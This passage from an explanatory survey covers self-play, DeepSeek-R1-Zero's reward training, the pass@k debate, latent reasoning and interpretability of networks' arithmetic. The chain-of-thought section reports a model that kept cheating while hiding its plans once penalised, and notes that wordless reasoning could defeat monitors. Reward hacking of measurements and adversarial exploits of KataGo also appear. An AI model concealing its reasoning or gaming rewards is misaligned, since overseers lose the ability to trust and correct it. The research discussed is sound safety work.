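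Ratings don't reveal this weakness. No human Go player has been rated above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower should win about one game in 1,600. But the formula assumes that skill is a single quantity, and AlphaGo Zero's rating was calculated mostly from games against similar programs.

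Self-play probably helps explain the blind spot, because the program trains only on positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side ever tries to trap a ring, the network never gets the feedback that would correct its evaluation of rings. It is less clear whether human games would have helped, because such rings are rare in them too and nobody compared KataGo with an equally strong program trained on human games. People avoid the mistake by counting the empty points next to a group to see whether it can be captured, a simple procedure they can apply to a group of any shape.

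KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and other researchers tried more thorough repairs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Because the transformer also failed, convolution's focus on small neighbourhoods is unlikely to be the only cause.

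Programs trained without human examples therefore still made errors, though different ones from those people make. These errors persisted because nothing in training exposed them. A program that learns from people has some protection against such errors, at least in situations people have already encountered.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argue in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI has taken most of what it can from human data and that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predict that data from experience will eventually far exceed the amount of human data.

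In part of the essay, Silver and Sutton directly state the ceiling premise for imitators. A machine that learns to reason from human examples may also inherit mistaken assumptions. If someone had trained such a machine five thousand years ago, they write, it might have explained physical events by spirits. They see a similar ceiling when human judges rate answers without trying them out, because a system then cannot learn ideas that are better than the judges realise. They propose rewarding systems for measurable effects in the world instead.

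Both men have since founded companies on this idea. Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports an interview in which he compared human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, and systems that teach themselves to a renewable source. The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep* (2026). The investment shows that investors find the argument plausible, but not that the method works outside games.

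Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 to pursue a more radical change. AlphaGo Zero stored its games and trained on positions drawn from the latest 500,000, whereas Oak Lab aims for algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", as The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports. Its long-term goal is a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton argues that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate what it produces, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He has a point about pure imitation, as move 37 illustrates, but developers can attach a source of evaluation to a language model, and many now do.

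### Whether the world is like Go

The obvious objection is that Go, unlike the real world, has exact rules and a clear winner. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their approach applies most directly to competitive two-player games in which both players can see the full state of the game.

Because Go has exact rules, a computer can reproduce the game perfectly, and AlphaGo Zero could gain experience quickly by playing against itself. In its first run, it finished about 19 games a second. A person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play as many games as it did in that run. A system that learns to treat patients or grow crops has to wait for the patient to recover or the crop to ripen. It could practise in a simulation, but the simulation would only approximate a real patient or crop.

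MuZero offers a partial answer, since it learned to look ahead without being given the rules. But it learned by playing huge numbers of games on a computer that applied those rules exactly. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", as summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system must keep correcting its approximations as it goes. If they are right, nobody can build a simulator for medicine as exact as the one for Go, and learning has to happen at the speed of real events. That is a good reason to want a much more efficient learning algorithm, which Oak Lab has yet to find.

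Human examples can be hard to do without, even in a game with exact rules and a clear winner. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II. It first learned from recordings of human players, because a player acting at random in such a complicated game hardly ever finds a sensible strategy.

The lack of a clear winner is harder to overcome. Even in Go, the scoring rules people use don't give a well-defined result if a game stops before the borders of each territory are settled. Human players can settle such cases with common sense, but a program can't rely on that, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a stricter rule that can score any position. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate or exam results, and would let users adjust what counts. But a program rewarded for a lower heart rate might recommend a drug when the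 user wanted to get fit. A system that searches for reward can find such gaps in a measurement, just as KataGo's opponents found a gap in its judgement by searching for one.

Choosing what to measure also brings back human judgement. A system could discover treatments that no doctor has thought of and still be limited by somebody's idea of health. Removing human examples doesn't remove this limit, because it comes from what the system is rewarded for. The limit matters least in fields where a program can check an answer exactly, as in much of mathematics and programming, and developers of language models have had the most success with rewards in those fields.

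## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained by reward instead of human examples

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero learned to reason about mathematics and programming problems from a reward for correct answers, with no worked solutions to copy. It started from a network that had already learned to predict trillions of words of text, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, started from random weights.

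### What DeepSeek removed and what it kept

Developers had usually taught language models to reason by having them imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give two reasons for skipping this stage: human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them, and human examples limit how well a model that copies them can perform. The first reason is plausible, since textbooks rarely show their authors' failed attempts. The second is too strong as a general rule, because ChessFormer beat the players it copied.

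DeepSeek kept much more than it removed. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights that was pretrained on web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model had therefore been trained on many examples of written reasoning, including some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models.

People also supplied the problems, many from examinations and programming contests, along with the correct answers or tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them. It used a fixed instruction to have the model write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded the model separately for keeping to that format. R1-Zero closed only part of one of the five routes of inheritance, the data.

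### One training step

DeepSeek's training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, and the model makes four attempts:

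| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notices that the remainders repeat every four powers | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Notices the same cycle but miscounts | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Multiplies 7 by 100 instead | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Guesses | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in attempt 1 slightly more probable and every token in the others slightly less so. To keep training stable, the procedure limits how much one step can change these probabilities and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

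If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct one would have received an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been correct or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage. A false step therefore becomes more likely if the solution happens to end correctly, and attempt 2 becomes less likely even though it contains the right idea. Useful steps turn up more often in correct solutions, so over many problems training favors them, even though the reward doesn't describe how to reason.

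R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. This produced about 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. At one bit per answer, the rewards total less than 700 kilobytes, and R1-Zero had no search like AlphaGo Zero's to supply more detailed feedback. Most of the information in the model must therefore have come from pretraining, though the rewards can still greatly change how a model uses that information.

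### What the model learned

The main test was the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem, a voting method that also helped ChessFormer. These figures are from the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. The first preprint gave 71.0% for single answers, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports.

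The 2024 AIME took place before DeepSeek stopped collecting pretraining text, so some of its problems could have ended up in that text despite the company's filters. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition held later that year, after the collection had ended.

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work. Three people listed words that suggest rethinking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". By the end of training, the model used them five to seven times as often as at the start, though some of that growth may reflect the longer answers. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

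In one solution, the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The wording comes from human text, but no one had shown the model when to stop and reconsider. It learned to do so more often because solutions in which it reconsidered were more often right.

### Why R1 went back to human examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Guo and colleagues think this happened because most of the pretraining text was in those two languages. Mixing languages did not change the reward for a correct answer.

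For R1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero and asked people to rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate a few thousand of these examples before applying reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. For an English question, a solution with 80 English words out of 100 would earn 0.8.

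R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". Guo and colleagues warn that R1's lively style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. People who take this style as a sign that R1 thinks like a person are partly responding to the editors' choices.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
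| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chatbot answers) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1 was far better than R1-Zero at conversation and programming, but it did worse on two of the tests of mathematics and science. Making a model reason in a human style may weaken some of its abilities, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because R1 also went through several other stages of training. In a more controlled test on a smaller model, the language reward left performance in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered it in programming.

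Training the base model to imitate the rewritten examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before it had any reinforcement learning of its own. A few thousand solutions can hardly have taught it much mathematics, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

### New reasoning or better selection

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason in new ways or only makes it choose more reliably among ways of reasoning it learned in pretraining.

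Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

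| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has lost its small chance of solving B, so the curves cross between 8 and 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

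With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For most of these problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the results on programming problems, since a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

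Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was quite high, although they checked only two problems. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. In their experiments, a model could exceed that limit through distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

A loss like the one on problem B can happen because training uses only a sample of the model's possible attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain no correct solution 44% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show how training can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one has appeared.

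Other evidence also suggests that the training draws on existing abilities. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen model improved greatly at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Models from other families generally did not. Many of these studies use Qwen, so their results may not hold for other models.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a small Qwen model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone.

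A few decisions can matter a great deal, even though these results make the effect of training look small. A chess player who took a grandmaster's advice on two moves in every fifty would probably win many more games. The borrowed tokens changed what followed them, and the solutions became almost twice as long. Training also did more than make the model favour what it already found most likely, as a low temperature did for ChessFormer. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues applied a similar sharpening to the base model's whole solutions, it helped somewhat on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

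### Replies and later evidence

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, was the main early reply. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests pass@k still fell at high *k*. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment did not test what reward can do with ordinary pretraining alone.

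Reinforcement learning could produce such gains by making each step more reliable. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this explanation with theory and experiments. The fact that the base model could in principle have written the solution is weak evidence that it already had the skill, since a program typing at random could also write it, given long enough.

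The example also shows how reward can help a model learn to solve a problem it initially never solves, contrary to a common argument. The model learns nothing directly from a group of attempts that all fail. But what it learns from other problems can help it find a solution, and reward can then make that solution more common.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable as the same run went on. Chance could account for some of the gains. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and may then succeed in a second round without having learned anything. Chance is less likely to explain why training only on the hardest group of problems raised the overall pass@256 above the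 base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

The crossing itself is less certain than it first seemed. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that researchers had used as primary evidence for the selection view. To count as a crossing, the trained model had to be significantly ahead of its base model at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number. Only one of the nine met this standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distort the result, because the base models' solutions ramble more and are cut off more often.

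Small tests make such crossings hard to establish. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, and reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20 would produce the same drop.

Yue and colleagues were probably right that training by reward usually makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. Their stronger claim, that the base model limits what this training can achieve, now looks wrong as a general rule. Longer training and harder problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve, at least on some tasks. However, most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than R1-Zero.

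The dispute also has little bearing on whether models can go beyond human reasoning as a whole. A long solution may be new even if people have written down every step in it, much as Abreu and colleagues' models combined facts that no single expert knew. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may also be using a method that no person taught it.

### A model that sets its own problems

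R1-Zero still depended on people to supply problems and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs neither from people. One language model invents programming tasks and solves them, while Python runs the programs and checks the answers.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, turning an input of 3 into an output of 7. The model may have to work out the output from the program and the input (deduction), find an input that produces the given output (abduction), or write a program that fits several examples (induction). Induction raises the same difficulty as the lamp with two switches, because infinitely many programs fit any list of examples. The model that sets the task therefore adds a short description of the program, and Python tests the answer on examples the solver has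 not seen.

The system must also learn to set useful problems. It makes several attempts at each proposed task, and the reward for proposing it is

1 − (share of attempts that succeed),

or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task that the model solves once earns 0.875 and one that it solves four times earns 0.5. This encourages tasks that are difficult but not impossible. Self-play in Go gives a similar benefit, because a player's opponent improves as fast as the player does.

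Zhao and colleagues began with a single program that returns its input. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights only on programming tasks it generated itself, and its scores rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its overall average was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. However, a Llama model gained less from this method (3.2 points) than from an established one that used human-selected problems (4.5 points).

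The phrase "zero data" applies only to this stage of training. Qwen had already learned from human text and code, and larger Qwen models gained more from the procedure. People also designed Python and chose the three kinds of task and the reward formula. Because the benchmark scores come from single attempts, they do not show whether the model had learned new ways of reasoning or become better at using those it already had.

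### Whether reasoning has to stay in human language

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't require the model to write the preceding steps in ordinary prose. The steps usually start out that way because the model learned from human text, but they can become less like ordinary prose with longer training. R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English was a mild example. When Apollo Research and OpenAI tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, its chains of thought contained familiar words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in places where they made little sense to a reader.

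Arun Jose found something similar in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of the models he tested wrote partly unreadable reasoning and then gave a clear answer. Accuracy fell sharply when he made a model answer using only the readable parts, so the unreadable text seemed to help. But when a model tried the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. The unreadable text may be a useful shorthand, or a harmless by-product that the reward never removed.

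Human-looking reasoning steps are weak evidence that a model reached its answer in a human way. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's answer changed when researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning.

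Some researchers have tried to make language models reason without words. A model normally turns the vector, or list of numbers, from its last layer into a single token, then takes that token as its next input. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys fewer than 17 bits, while a vector of several hundred numbers can hold far more. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, describes Coconut, a method that skips the token and feeds the vector straight back into the network.

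Coconut did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required searching through many possibilities. A written chain must commit to one next step, but the vectors seemed to represent several at once. Written reasoning worked better on school mathematics problems. Coconut also relied heavily on human language, because the researchers first trained it on written steps and then replaced these with vectors a few at a time. The method worked poorly without that gradual replacement.

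A 2025 model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues passes its internal vectors through the same group of layers repeatedly before producing each token, and more repetitions improve its answers on harder problems. The model learned from human text and produces text in human language, but it didn't need written reasoning as a starting point, and its intermediate steps don't have to be sentences.

Developers have a reason to keep models reasoning in words even if reasoning in vectors turns out to work better. People can read a chain of thought for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which warned that vector reasoning or further reinforcement learning could take this ability away.

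Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good is also risky. OpenAI had found earlier that year that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its reward programs access to the chains of thought during a small part of the training of several Claude models. Such an error could make the reasoning easier to read but less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer.

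OpenAI published more encouraging results in March 2026. It asked reasoning models to change how they wrote their chains of thought, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models usually failed, although they could follow similar instructions in their final answers. A model that struggles to control its written reasoning should also struggle to disguise it on purpose, but the reasoning could still gradually become less readable during training.

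## How networks do arithmetic and whether their concepts are human

A model's written steps can differ from the calculation that produces its answer, so researchers also study the numbers inside the network. Arithmetic suits this work well because the right answer is certain and people already know several ways to reach it.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a small network adds. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network, a single-layer transformer, received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

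At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those pairs right. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

The method it had learned turns numbers into angles, as on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The angles add up to 480 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 120, which is 4 o'clock.

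The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them as in school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 270 and 210 degrees, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and −0.5. The formulas give −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on a 12-hour clock score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours they would score 0.998. Such a small lead is easy to lose. The network gets a clearer result by using several clocks that run at different speeds. Suppose the hand of a second clock moves 150 degrees an hour:

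| Candidate for 9 + 7 | Score on the slow clock | Score on the fast clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds, at which the hand goes round 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times in 113 steps. They checked their account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds made the network much less accurate, while removing everything else made it slightly more accurate. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the network uses the information.

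The jump in accuracy was less sudden than it looked, because the circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, while the network still relied on memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so the penalty gradually removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without this penalty or something like it never made the jump. The penalty is an inductive bias that people chose, but it contains no trigonometry.

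*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in another network, an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures. But changing the training settings can produce a different method for the same task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). One variant, which researchers nicknamed "Pizza", uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles.

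Modular multiplication puzzled researchers for longer, because the networks seemed to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used mathematics suited to addition. An analysis suited to multiplication shows that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 times 6 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 243, or 5 modulo 7. People multiplied in much the same way for centuries with tables of logarithms and slide rules. A network's method can therefore look alien just because people are using the wrong mathematics to study it.

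These networks did not inherit their methods from people, since nobody showed them the steps of a calculation. But the methods use identities that mathematicians had known for centuries, so they are not foreign to people.

### Addition in language models

A language model, by contrast, has read many worked sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, which got between 77% and 98% of sums right when both numbers were below 100. They found that the models represent numbers roughly as a helix, like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase grows with its size, and its position around the staircase repeats. The representation combines several of these rotations, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

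On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees. In 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 become 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 180, which stands for 5, the last digit of 95.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model an addition problem and replaced its representation of the first number with a helix version of a different number. In GPT-J, one of the models, this raised the score of the new answer 86% as much as copying the whole representation of the new number did, although the helix describes a number with only nine quantities. The figure was only 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

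The periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit the way people write numbers. A model trained on the texts of a society that counted in twelves would presumably have different ones. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because people count in base ten, so the evidence for it is less independent. These models seem to have inherited human notation but not the arithmetic procedure that schools teach for it.

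Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other finds that it ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. On paper, carrying the 1 makes the answer 95 rather than 85. Here the estimate distinguishes between the two, so it only has to be right to within about five.

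The component that adds 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no obvious sum. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995, 36 years after 1959, and the component helped the model predict that year in a citation to it. When researchers replaced the component with the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that had just memorised the answer to 36 + 59 would not behave like this.

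These accounts are incomplete. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that most studies ignore carrying and that none has found a component that handles it properly. For instance, changing 36 + 52 to 36 + 59 should change the last digit of the answer from 8 to 5 and, because of the carry, the tens digit from 8 to 9. The helix experiments do not settle how models handle carrying, because they replaced whole numbers rather than single digits. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

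Some networks do use the school method. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts the clean digit-by-digit procedures that researchers have found in small models trained only on arithmetic with Claude's mixture of estimates and memorised facts.

### The model's explanation of its method

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found that the model had used the same internal components as before.

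Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing them "in its head".

People show this kind of gap too. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the pair's quality, the kind of reason people normally give, and denied that its position had mattered.

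Training may narrow the gap. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models trained on a fixed set of explanations of their own behaviour later drifted in that behaviour, their explanations changed with it, and described the new behaviour better than the training explanations did. But these explanations covered what the models did, not the steps inside them. To train a model to describe its own arithmetic, somebody would first have to know how it does arithmetic.

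### Whether networks converge

Unlike the few concepts of arithmetic, most human concepts, such as "furniture" or "danger", have no exact definitions. One way to test whether networks share these concepts is to check which things a network represents as similar.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that people see only shadows of an underlying reality. In one test, they gave 1,024 pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, made the same kind of list from a language model's representations of the captions, and counted the overlap. If three pictures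 appeared on both lists, the score would be 0.3.

The better a language model was, the more its lists tended to agree with those of the vision networks. The highest average agreement was about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, argues that part of the trend comes from how researchers measure it. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The best of 1,600 will usually be higher than the best of 100, even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance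 by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities mostly stopped rising with model size. Larger networks were still more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. For example, two networks might both place a lighthouse near a harbour, but at different distances.

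Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed a real trend because of how it treats the best match across layers. They regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question. Nobody in this exchange denies that different networks overlap to some extent in which things they represent as similar. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

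### Agreement with people

Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took 1,854 everyday objects and asked models which of three was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million answers from a language model and a similar number from a model that also takes in pictures, then looked for a small set of properties that would predict the choices. They needed 66, and many were easy to name, such as being an animal or having to do with food. The objects fell into groups like those in people's answers.

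The result shows that the models can sort objects much as people do. It is weaker evidence of how they learned to do so, because their training text is full of human categories. A model trained on thousands of recipes, for example, can learn from them that carrots and onions belong together rather than discovering it independently.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) gives evidence about the concepts a model uses while it works out an answer. For each word in a Claude model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change in the model's internal representation would make it more likely to write that word, then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern for each word, which they could look for, remove or swap. In one example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside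 the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

Human words therefore name at least some of the concepts that these models reason with. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about 25 of the patterns linked to such words are typically active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero.

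Much of the remaining nine-tenths of the model appears to handle grammar and bookkeeping, so it should not all be counted as alien. The method also favours human concepts because it detects only patterns linked to single items in the model's vocabulary, most of which are words or parts of words. Some of the lists it produced made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were noise or concepts without a name.

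### Features that people miss

The clearest differences between networks and people are in vision. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests using pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so only 22% of the time.

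This difference has shrunk, so the preference for texture was evidently not a permanent feature of machine vision. Geirhos and colleagues raised the network's figure to about 81% by training it on pictures with scrambled textures. In 2023 Google reported 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer trained on ordinary pictures.

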